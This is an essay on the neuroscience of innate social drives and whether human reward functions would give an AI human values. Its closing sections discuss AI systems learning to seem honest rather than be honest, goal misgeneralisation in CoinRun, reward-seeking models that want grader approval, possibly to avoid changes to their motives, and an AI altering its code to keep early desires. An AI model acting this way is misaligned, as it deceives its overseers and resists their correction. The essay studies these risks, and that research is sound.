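The hand-recognition model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which starts from a simple motion cue, is closer to Byrnes's mechanism. According to Asterisk, the model can then learn where people are looking. It assumes that infants have an innate face detector that draws their attention to the eyes, and that people tend to look at hands. The model can therefore use the position of a hand as the correct answer when it learns to judge gaze direction from the appearance of the eyes. A child who can follow a parent's gaze can attend to the same things, which helps the child imitate the parent and understand other minds.

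This shows that a few crude innate cues could, in principle, teach a learner about something as subtle as attention. But the model only learns to recognise things. Connecting that ability to rewards would take a further step.

### Why the innate circuits are not enough

If some version of this is right, a person's reward at a given moment has the form

r = R(x, a),

where x stands for the senses and the state of the body, and a stands for the outputs of the thought assessors. The rule R is largely innate, but a depends on connections that the person has learned. Someone with a complete map of the hypothalamus and brainstem might work out R and still not know what this person finds rewarding, because the map wouldn't show which thoughts activate the assessors.

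To explain imprinting in geese, Byrnes proposes that a gosling has an assessor for its mother that learns only during a critical period, 13–16 hours after hatching, and never changes again. Goslings separated from their mothers will imprint on a boot. Two goslings with identical innate circuits could therefore find different things rewarding, with one drawn to a goose and the other to a boot.

Inferring rewards from an adult's choices or dopamine has the opposite problem, because the results combine R with everything the adult has learned. Raising animals differently can help separate the two. In 2016, Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. This suggests that the rhythm is innate and the syllables are learned. Researchers can't run that experiment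 on human children, so they would have to compare adopted children or different cultures, where they control far less of what each child learns.

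## Which innate drives might underlie human compassion and norm-following?

Most of what researchers know about the neurons behind innate social drives comes from mice, because experimenters can't isolate people for days, record from their hypothalamus and switch chosen neurons on and off, as they do with mice. Theories of human compassion and conscience start from these findings but have much less evidence.

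### A need for company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage and kept each one alone for up to five days. The longer the sisters had been apart, the more time they spent together when they met again. One hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Dulac compares this to hunger and describes "some type of 'counter'" that tracks how much the animal has to make up.

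To look for the counter, the researchers used a tiny implanted microscope to record neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as its companion returned. Another group did the reverse. Activating the isolation neurons with light made mice that already had company seek more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. When the researchers silenced these neurons in isolated mice, the mice were less eager for contact at the reunion.

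Activating the reunion neurons had roughly the opposite effects. Isolated mice sought less contact, and they preferred the chamber where the activation happened. These neurons inhibit the isolation neurons and also send fibres to the ventral tegmental area, one of the homes of the dopamine neurons. Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when companions met. Liu and colleagues had therefore found a likely source of reward upstream of dopamine, where it is easier to separate from expectation. (Silencing the reunion neurons had no clear effect, perhaps because the method missed some of them.)

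Mice judge whether they have company mainly by touch. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters but not touch them, were as eager for contact afterwards as mice kept entirely alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel they sought less contact with other mice. Touching the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the neurons that are active during isolation and excited about 35% of those active during reunion.

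So this drive seems to respond to something like gentle touch rather than to other mice as such, though in a mouse's normal life that touch comes from other mice. This may not be true of all mice, because a strain less affected by isolation showed no preference for the cloth.

### A gate for mating

In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) found a similar reliance on touch in male mice. When they stimulated certain neurons in the medial preoptic area, the males sang and tried to mount females, other males, a toy mouse and a ball. The males mounted only if they were touching the other mouse or object during the stimulation, and numbing their faces stopped the mounting.

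To find where the brain combines the drive with the touch, the researchers recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine regions while a robotic arm brought an object to each mouse's face. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons responded more strongly to touch and stimulation together than to either alone, compared with 5–15% elsewhere. The researchers then silenced one type of neuron there in seven males. These males still sang to females and investigated them, but only one tried to mount, compared with all seven males in the control group.

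Marblestone cites this work in Asterisk as evidence that the hypothalamus shapes social behaviour. The drive comes from the hypothalamus, but the gate that releases the behaviour is in the thalamus. The experiment also measured only what the males did, so it doesn't show what they found rewarding. *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward* partly fills this gap, reporting that activating a set of preoptic neurons in males triggers mating and releases dopamine, and that mice will work to stimulate those neurons themselves.

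### What the count of cell types implies

Marblestone's broader evidence for elaborate innate drives is that Fei Chen and colleagues found a large share of mouse cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In one case that fits, Liu and colleagues matched their isolation neurons to one cell type in an existing atlas of the preoptic region, and most of their reunion neurons to another. If many other cell types have equally specific functions, the hypothalamus could support many drives.

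But we can't infer the length of that list from the number of cell types, partly because one type can do several jobs. When Liu and colleagues stimulated the isolation neurons' fibres in one region, mice avoided the place but ate normally. When they stimulated the fibres in another region, mice ate less but didn't seem to mind the stimulation. The count is also weak evidence about whether the cortex starts out without knowledge, because genes could build knowledge in through the connections between similar cells. It is better evidence that the innate circuits are elaborate than that everything else is learned.

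### How the brain might detect someone else's feelings

A need for touch wouldn't explain why people are glad to hear a friend's good news over the phone. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024, revised 2026) proposes a circuit that could. Compassion requires innate circuits to react to someone else's feelings, but these circuits have direct access only to a person's own.

Suppose Maya has promised to help Daniel move house. She is tired but turns up, and Daniel smiles at her when he opens the door. According to Byrnes, several things happen within a fraction of a second.

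1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact switch on a signal in Maya's hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. This signal briefly cuts off her attention to her own body. Her cortex can still represent a feeling, but the feeling now has to fit what she is attending to, which is Daniel. It settles on pleasure instead of tiredness.
3. A thought assessor, one of Byrnes's learned predictors, has learned from Maya's own life to recognise pleasure, and it responds.
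4. The innate circuit receives the pleasure signal and the other-person signal together, and treats the pleasure as Daniel's.

The assessor must not learn at that moment. If it did, the absence of pleasure in Maya's own body would gradually train it to stop responding to other people's feelings. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain turns this learning off whenever attention is away from the body.

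He concludes that innate social reactions can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think, because the brainstem could not use the information that someone is looking at a sofa.

Byrnes is fairly confident about this way of reading other people's feelings, but he calls the specific drives he builds from it speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Four rewards from one circuit

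Two more quantities determine how Maya reacts to Daniel's pleasure. One is whether her brain classes him as a friend or an enemy. The other is her arousal on noticing him, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of the rule is

reward = f × a × p,

where f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is arousal, and p is how pleased the other person seems. If Daniel is a friend (f = 1), matters moderately to Maya (a = 0.5) and looks pleased (p = 0.8), her reward is 0.4. If he were a hated rival, the same smile would give −0.4, and she would enjoy his disappointment. Byrnes gives no numbers, and he thinks the real rule is messier, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

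In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts the results into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The circuit can respond to approval without a separate detector for it, because eye contact, or someone coming up and saying "hey", triggers it especially strongly, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. People could therefore differ in which reward dominates. Someone who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would come to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite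 pattern, because they notice the distant voice but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

Sympathy Reward can also make people callous. If Daniel's suffering is unpleasant for Maya, she can feel better by helping him or by no longer noticing it. She might look away, persuade herself that he is fine, or come to see him as unimportant, as an enemy or as not quite a person. Byrnes explains dehumanisation this way. Sympathy alone would also give her some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing such things.

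### Pride in a kept promise

A month later, Maya has promised to return Daniel's drill, but she would rather stay in bed. Although Daniel isn't there to smile or frown, picturing him can trigger the other-person signal, because that signal has its own thought assessor. The thought of letting him down is faintly punishing, and the thought of his face when she arrives is faintly rewarding.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* (2025) that people give themselves these small rewards perhaps 10,000 times a day and feel them as pride. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed.

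Pride also shapes how Maya sees herself. To think "I'm someone who keeps promises", she has to imagine herself from the outside, which brings to mind how other people would react. The thought feels good if people she likes or admires would approve. She then treats the wish to keep her promise as part of who she is, and the wish to stay in bed as a weakness. If her friends admired spontaneity and found reliable people dull, she might see it the other way round.

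This account includes nothing innate about promises. People pick up norms from those they like and find important, so the same circuit could support honesty in one group and wearing baggy jeans in another. The feeling can also persist, at least for a while, when nobody will find out, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside stays nervous even though she knows it can't escape.

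A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that its account explains why people follow norms but not why they *enforce* them. If nobody had ever punished a promise-breaker, Maya couldn't know that punishing one would impress her friends. Byrnes replied that anger first arises from ordinary conflicts, as when one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. Getting angry at promise-breakers then becomes a way to show that you value promises. This is plausible, but he admits he hasn't worked out how a quarrel over dinner leads one sister to see the other as an enemy.

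### Is approval rewarding only because of what it brings?

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is one way norms spread. Byrnes could accept both claims, but he would disagree with someone who added that people learn to like approval, as they learn to like money, because it tends to come before food, help and comfort.

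If approval is a secondary reward, it should lose its appeal when it stops leading to anything else, and people who grew up where it brought few benefits should care about it much less. On Byrnes's hypothesis, cultures would differ in what people approve of, but approval would be rewarding even if it brought no other benefits. He also cites heritability research to attribute much of the variation in personality within a culture to innate differences. But even if the desire for approval is partly heritable, that wouldn't show the particular circuit he proposes exists.

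An experiment that USC Dornsife describes could fit either a learned or an innate explanation of compassion. Participants came to care more about someone whose happiness the researchers had linked to the participants' own rewards, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. Learning could explain this, but Byrnes also expects people to start classing someone as a friend when good things happen around that person, after which the innate circuit would make them care. A longer experiment might separate the two explanations, because concern that was only a secondary reward should eventually fade, like a mouse's interest in a click that no longer brings water.

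### Could general drives be enough?

People might also be social without any social drives. *Curiosity* rewards an agent for learning something new, and *empowerment* rewards it for having more influence over what happens next. Other people are informative and useful, so an agent with these two drives might seek company, cooperate and protect its reputation. But it should lose interest in people who can no longer teach it anything or help it, so these drives alone can't easily explain why someone would spend years caring for a parent with advanced dementia.

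The mouse experiments suggest that curiosity doesn't explain the need for company. Liu and colleagues found that isolated mice didn't investigate objects more than usual, and that isolation weakened their preference for unfamiliar mice.

In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued instead that empathy needs no special machinery, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will naturally respond when someone else is in a similar situation. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Your foot doesn't hurt when someone else stubs a toe, so an ordinary reward learner should soon learn the difference.

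Evidence from brain damage could in principle help decide between Byrnes's and Millidge's accounts. If Byrnes is right, some small group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem should be necessary for both compassion and the desire for approval, but not for hunger or the fear of pain. If Millidge is right, empathy should survive the loss of any such group as long as ordinary reward learning still works.

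### Specialised modules

Many evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection built separate mechanisms for particular social problems. *Pride*, from UCSB's Center for Evolutionary Psychology, starts from the fact that our ancestors' lives depended on how much others valued them. On this view, pride and shame may be estimates of an act's social consequences, which the mind can weigh against the act's direct benefits.

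If that's right, Maya's pride should closely follow how much the people she depends on value a kept promise. On Byrnes's account, her pride should depend on whom she is thinking of and how she feels about them. He points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. This looks like a problem for the estimate theory, since teenagers depend on adults for nearly everything. Its defenders could reply that teenagers' peers will matter more to them later.

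Byrnes rejects some of these proposed instincts, such as one for self-deception, as implausible given how the brain works. But his circuit, combined with a lot of experience, could also produce an accurate sense of what other people value. Both the evolutionary psychologists' account of what pride is for and Byrnes's account of how the brain produces it would then be correct.

### Looking for the circuit

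Byrnes guesses that the other-person signal is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, the area Liu and colleagues studied. Their reunion neurons are an unlikely match because they responded specifically to reunion with a companion, while the signal Byrnes describes should also respond to strangers and young. He suggests finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then tracing its outputs and testing each target in turn.

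Byrnes expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. Nobody has found the friend and enemy groups, but if researchers did, activating the enemy group in a rat should make another rat's distress rewarding. The evidence from rats so far concerns only the friendly half of the circuit. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped one if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes acknowledges a simpler explanation, that rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding. He hasn't found any evidence that rats make an effort to harm rats they hate.

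Researchers could test some parts of the hypothesis in people. Byrnes used to think that people crave approval from those they admire, but now thinks that how high-stakes an encounter feels matters more. Pupils widen with arousal within about a second, so researchers could check whether pupil size predicts the effect of praise better than admiration does. Byrnes also expects thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, to care more about status relative to compassion, though he hasn't checked. A positive result on either test would support the role of arousal in the rule, but wouldn't show that the rest of the circuit exists.

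Dulac (2025) writes in *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* that evidence from humans and animals increasingly points to social contact as a basic need. But someone can need company without being kind. Evidence on the neurons behind human kindness is scarce because the hypothalamus contains hundreds of tiny groups of neurons, many of which nobody has studied even in mice, and brain scans are too slow and coarse to detect one group that is active for a fraction of a second. Introspection is little help with events that brief, and most adult social behavior is learned, which makes it hard to infer innate drives from it.

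Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain could be only years away. The diagram could show whether any groups of neurons have the connections he predicts. Researchers would still have to switch those groups on and off to find out what they do, as they did with the fly's dopamine neurons.

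## Would human innate rewards give an AI human values after a different upbringing?

If early experience can determine whether a gosling follows a goose or a boot, it might also determine what an AI with human rewards comes to care about. Even if engineers copied the human reward function into an AI without error, the AI might not come to care about the things people care about, because its body, culture, companions, speed of learning and power over others could all be unlike ours.

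In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that human innate drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI, because they have always come with a human body, a human culture and human speed. His *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12 two paths forward* (2022, revised 2026) describes two arguments that designers could make for the safety of such an AI. The easier one predicts the AI's behaviour from how people behave, but it works only if the AI falls within the human range in every respect. It won't, so designers will need the harder argument, which requires knowing how each innate drive combines with experience to form moral feelings. Byrnes says no textbook explains this yet.

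### What would be different for an AI

Byrnes doesn't think an AI needs a body to be intelligent. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life, and adds that programmers could supply a virtual body or simulated hormones if these turned out to matter. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence requires a body, but the example doesn't show that an AI without one would develop human values, because Nolan still felt hunger and grew up among people. The mice in Dulac's laboratory relied mainly on touch to sense whether they had company, so an AI with the same drive and no skin might stay lonely however many others it talked to.

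An AI might also apply its social drives to the wrong things. In people, the innate detectors that Byrnes proposes reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. An AI with slightly different detectors, or with the same detectors but different experience, might be indifferent to people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

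The effect of power is harder to reason about, and Byrnes argues both sides. Fear of getting caught helps keep him honest, but it would not restrain a superintelligent AI that could think of lies nobody would ever detect. But he also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he is honest mostly because he takes pride in it, and that this kind of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, though only under certain conditions. His evidence is introspection and a few examples, such as Lee Kuan Yew, who in his view stayed fairly humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore.

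### Similar drives, different upbringings

Nobody can raise a person outside human society as an experiment, but comparing cultures gives some idea of how upbringing affects values. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) had people play it in small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and found that typical offers varied widely between societies.

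Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) compared cities using a game about contributing to a common pot. Suppose four players have 20 coins each, and every coin in the pot pays 0.4 coins to each player. If everyone contributes all their coins, each player ends up with 32. If one player keeps her coins while the others contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 44 and they each end up with 24. Players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some cities they mostly punished people who had contributed little, while in others many also punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had.

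If innate drives are much the same everywhere, as these comparisons assume, they can support quite different ideas of what deserves punishment. This fits Byrnes's theory, in which people want approval and learn from those around them how to get it. But the games measure behavior, which depends on beliefs as well as values. Someone may offer little because she expects others to accept it, rather than because she cares less about fairness.

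Romanian orphanages provided a much harsher comparison, and in one case a randomised one. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide which of them would move to foster families that the researchers had selected and trained. The other children received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The researchers also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

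Random assignment makes the two groups' innate temperaments similar on average, so a lasting difference between them must come from how they grew up. In follow-ups to age 16–18, foster care had its largest effects, about a third to three-fifths of a standard deviation, on IQ and on disorders of social relatedness, such as being too familiar with strangers. These effects lasted even though all but 13 of the children in usual care had also moved to families by age 18. According to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024), the foster-care group was less irritable at 16.

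The trial also measured *callous-unemotional traits*, which include little guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. Psychologists study these traits in children as possible precursors of psychopathy. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that, at 12, children who had lived in institutions had more of them than children who never had. The effect of foster care is less clear. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, notes that children randomly assigned to foster care and those assigned to usual care did not differ significantly in their scores, but that those in usual care were 7.2 times likelier to score above a cut-off for high levels. Foster care might mostly prevent extreme cases, but dividing a small sample at a cut-off can also make a chance difference look large, so I would not put much weight on the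 7.2.

The effect was stronger in boys. According to the review, this may be because it seemed to depend on how responsive a boy's caregiver had been to his distress when he was three and a half, not on how warm the caregiver was. If this holds up, someone planning an upbringing would need to know which parts of good care produce the effect, because affection alone might not be enough.

A second group of Romanian children left institutions for families in Britain after the government fell in 1989. Most had entered care in early infancy, so the institutions were unlikely to have selected children who already had problems. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that children who spent more than six months in the institutions had difficulties that persisted into adulthood, including emotional symptoms, autistic-type symptoms and overfamiliarity with strangers. *Early childhood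 deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) reports that those who spent less than six months there were largely unaffected.

This might mean that social development needs certain experiences in the first months of life. But among children who entered as newborns, those who stayed longer were also older when they left, so it's hard to separate the length of the deprivation from its timing. Some children also improved later. A 2026 follow-up, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that children who received psychological therapy or special educational support tended to improve more, even after the researchers accounted for how long the deprivation had lasted.

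Another problem with using deprivation studies as evidence about a fixed reward function is that neglect may have changed the children's reward functions. Foster care in Bucharest improved the children's physical growth as well as their behaviour, so neglect might have impaired the development of their innate circuits, which wouldn't happen to a reward function written in code. The studies also cover only upbringings that lacked something essential, so we can't infer from them what values would come from an upbringing that was rich in experience but unlike any human childhood.

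### Different temperaments, similar upbringings

The opposite comparison looks at people who differ in their genes but grow up in similar homes. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, the simplest explanation is that genes affect it. In the standard model, researchers divide the variation in a trait into three parts. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

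genes = 2(r₁ − r₂), shared home = 2r₂ − r₁, everything else = 1 − r₁.

"Everything else" includes luck, separate friends and errors of measurement.

| Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared home | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | −10% | 50% |

Adult personality in rich countries looks roughly like the first row, as Byrnes explains in *Heritability* (2025). This fits a broader 2015 analysis by Polderman and colleagues, which pooled 50 years of twin research on 17,804 traits in about 14.5 million twin pairs and found that genes accounted for about half the variation on average.

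The last row can't be literally right, because a home can't explain a negative share of the variation. Such results can appear when genes act in combination, because fraternal twins share only about a quarter of gene *pairs*. The model then overestimates the simple effects of genes and hides any effect of the home. Adoption studies avoid this problem, and they generally find that the home matters little. Adoptive siblings are hardly more alike in personality as adults than strangers are, while biological siblings are about as alike when raised apart as when raised together.

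Twin studies also suggest that genes contribute substantially to callous-unemotional traits. This is some evidence that ordinary good parenting won't make every child compassionate, and it fits the idea that some people have weaker innate social rewards. Byrnes thinks heritable differences in reward functions are a major reason personality is heritable.

But a heritable trait doesn't necessarily come from an innate reward. Byrnes's essay repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves, bullies and refuses to teach red-haired children. Genes for red hair would appear to be genes for low IQ, and a twin study would correctly count the effect as genetic, even though it came entirely from how people treated the children. Genes for timidity could work partly in the same way. A small, weak child has more to fear from rough play and may learn to be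 cautious even with an ordinary reward function.

The low figure for the shared home also measures only how much the differences between homes explain the differences between adults. If every family in a study talks to its babies, then talking to babies will explain none of the variation, however essential it is. Byrnes therefore limits the conclusion to fairly common middle-class ways of raising children. This excludes extreme neglect, severe poverty and anything new, as an AI's upbringing would certainly be.

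### Fish raised in a computer

Researchers can vary upbringing much more freely in animals than in humans, and more freely still in machines. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) put neural networks into simulated fish and raised them in copies of the tanks that other researchers had used for young zebrafish. Each simulated fish saw the tank through a camera on its head and learned by reinforcement. Its only reward was for curiosity, roughly for seeing things it could not yet predict, and it received no reward for being near other fish.

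At first the 20 fish in a tank moved at random, but by the end of training they swam in groups. The researchers measured how strongly they attracted one another with a rule from the earlier zebrafish work. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, the chance that it turns towards the first side is

P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2,

where p is the share of time it spends responding to others. In real zebrafish, p rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.54 in adults. With two fish on the left and one on the right, a six-day-old therefore turns left about 50% of the time, and an adult 59%. McGraw and colleagues tried four versions of the curiosity reward, and all four produced values of p at least as high as in adult zebrafish.

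In another experiment, they raised four orange fish together and four blue fish together, then let each fish choose between the two colours. Most spent almost all their time near the familiar colour. Real zebrafish also preferred the pigment type they had grown up with, whatever their own, but spent only about 62% of their time near fish of that type.

Two controls showed that the social behaviour depended on both the curiosity reward and growing up in company. Artificial fish that had the same reward but grew up alone showed little or no preference for either group. Fish that grew up in company but had only a thousandth of the usual reward showed weaker preferences than the original fish.

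The reward did not need to refer to other fish because, in a bare tank, other fish are the least predictable things to look at. If the tank had contained a television, the same reward might have led the fish to watch that. McGraw and colleagues found that the fish also grouped in a more realistic ocean scene with drifting particles and moving light, so the result doesn't depend on one bare tank. Otherwise, they deliberately made the artificial environment as similar as possible to the real one. They therefore tested whether similar surroundings lead to similar behaviour, but an AI with human rewards would grow up in very different surroundings from a human's.

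They also stopped all learning before testing which fish the others preferred. They justify this by comparing it with the critical periods of real animals, and they expect curiosity to produce social behaviour only if such a period exists. A curious fish that kept learning might lose interest in its companions and approach the strangers. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning for as long as it exists, so any fondness it developed through curiosity might not last. The fish also only stayed near one another, which is much less than caring how the others feel.

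The experiment raises the practical worry that an AI brought up mostly among other AIs might favour them over people, if its early companions determine whom it treats as its own kind.

### Drives, culture or a designed match

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes argues that innate drives eventually outweigh upbringing. A child may learn to be obedient at home because obeying feels best around strict parents. As an adult, she tries many ways of living as she moves, changes jobs, falls in love and meets new people, and she keeps the ones that suit her own reward function. Her parents are at a disadvantage even while she lives with them, because they might praise her a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might reward herself for them 3,000 times a day.

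One of his arguments supports the opposite view at least as well. To show that adults keep learning, he points out that most Americans once opposed gay marriage and later came to accept it. Human genes hardly changed over that period, so people with much the same innate rewards adopted a very different moral view because the society around them had changed. This is good evidence that childhood doesn't fix a person's values, but also that culture strongly influences them.

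Those who think culture dominates can also argue that people may absorb some ways of thinking without any reward. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that people get many distinctively human mental skills from culture, and a reader of Byrnes's work suggested that kindness might spread the same way, as something children take for granted. Byrnes replied that there is no culture where people are kind because it has never occurred to them to be mean. They know about both options and have to prefer one. I find this convincing for kindness in general, but what counts as kind and who deserves kindness could still depend heavily on culture.

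The twin evidence suggests where each influence is strongest. Byrnes cites research in which the shared home strongly affected which political party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. Religious affiliation also depends strongly on the home. He explains other cases by what people have had a chance to try. Nearly everyone has tried lying by adulthood and found out whether it suits them. Few people will discover that they would love needlework, or life in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, unless somebody introduces them to it.

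If he is right, a person's innate rewards matter most for choices that everybody encounters. An AI would encounter different choices. It might be able to copy itself, edit its own motives or talk to a million people at once, and no human has found out whether those things feel good. So we can't assume that it would develop the same habits as people, even if its rewards were identical.

In an essay that Byrnes quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that children often respond to loving parents by becoming kind only because evolution built that response into them. A machine that cares only about paperclips would still care only about them after a loving childhood. Byrnes adds that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees as members of the family, sometimes with terrible injuries. On this view, designers have to work out a learner's built-in responses and its environment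 together, since the same upbringing can affect different learners quite differently.

The evidence supports this last position best. The controls in the fish experiment are the clearest evidence for it, and the Romanian studies suggest that people also need particular experiences for their social drives to develop normally. Drives seem to matter more than parenting for adult personality, but only across the range of homes that twin and adoption studies cover. Everyone in the human studies, including the children in institutions, had a human body, learned at human speed and lived among people who could hold them to account, so we can't use this evidence to predict what human rewards would produce without those conditions.

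### Designing a childhood for an AI

Byrnes suggests starting from the assumption that a brain-like AGI's childhood won't matter, because the AGI would keep learning. Programmers can design its early surroundings, but it will later spend a long time in the real world, which they can't design. He then gives several reasons why this assumption is too simple, including that an AI might take irreversible actions before outgrowing its early habits, or alter its own code to preserve the desires it had when young.

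The obvious proposal is to raise the AI in a loving human family. Jilk and others (2017) suggest that engineers first work out the human social instincts and install them, which avoids Yudkowsky's objection. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but doubts it is practical. By his rough estimate, a brain-like AI might run 1,000 times as fast as a person and get 20 years of experience in a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that alone would take about seven months, and a less careful competitor could skip it. Running copies in parallel would help, because ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then combine what they had learned, though they might learn somewhat less than one copy that had all ten conversations in turn.

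Byrnes therefore suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos of people, which it could do at high speed. He thinks people in educated Western societies overestimate how much children need direct teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that it is rare in most cultures. Videos alone would not be enough, because the AI could learn to feel sympathy for the people in them but would get no experience of approval, since those people aren't reacting to it. For that, Byrnes proposes ordinary conversation, in which a person sets the AI a problem and is pleased when it finds a solution.

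Parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire, but designers could label the people in the videos as admirable or not and adjust how the AI feels about each of them. Byrnes still sees a serious problem with relying on admiration. Suppose the AI admires an honest man, Hugh, and wants his approval. Hugh approves when the AI is honest, but also when it merely seems honest. Byrnes expects the AI to first learn to seem honest, because that is what predicts Hugh's immediate reaction.

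Byrnes prefers to start from something the AI already enjoys. A man who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then becomes proud of his own wine knowledge. Similarly, an AI that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes believes his own honesty developed this way, though he is unsure how the mechanism works. He would also keep some live approval from real people, and says the right balance between the two is an open question.

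## Does an agent come to want what its reward measures?

If a person can't tell an honest AI from one that only seems honest, that person's approval can train either motive. Reward and motive can differ in this way in any system that learns from reward. A reward function scores what happens, while a motive is whatever the agent uses to choose its actions. Reward can shape motives only through learning, so even if engineers knew the human reward function exactly, they couldn't infer an AI's future motives from it alone.

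### Running right instead of getting the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on agents that had learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of a system doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

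An ordinary learning rule can produce this mistake. Suppose an agent predicts the reward for a move from two features. "This leads right" has a strength of 1, and "this leads to the coin" has a strength of 0.5 because the coin is small on the screen. The agent multiplies each strength by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and after each move the agent adds to each weight 0.4 times the error (the reward minus the prediction) times the feature's strength. If going right always earns 1, the weights settle at 0.8 for going right and 0.4 for the coin. The prediction is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, so the error is zero and the weights stop changing.

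Now someone moves the coin to the left.

| Attempt | Predicted reward for going right | Predicted reward for going left to the coin | Choice | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| Second | 0.48 | 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.2 | Right | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.17 | 0.2 | Left | 1 |

An agent that keeps learning recovers after three failures, but one with frozen weights never recovers. The training scores were perfect, so nobody could have detected the problem from them.

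The example depends on the right-hand edge being easier to notice than the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and also found that salient features had a strong influence. For an AI with human social rewards, the coin might be a friend's happiness and the right-hand edge a smile.

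### Pursuing the reward itself

Some researchers expect a capable agent to end up aiming at the reward. An agent that understands its training can work out what earns reward and do it, which works in almost any task, including those where a habit like running right fails. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a *reward-seeker* and the automated process that scores its work the *grader*. A reward-seeker might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are about as plausible as wanting a high reward in the current task, and that they carry different risks.

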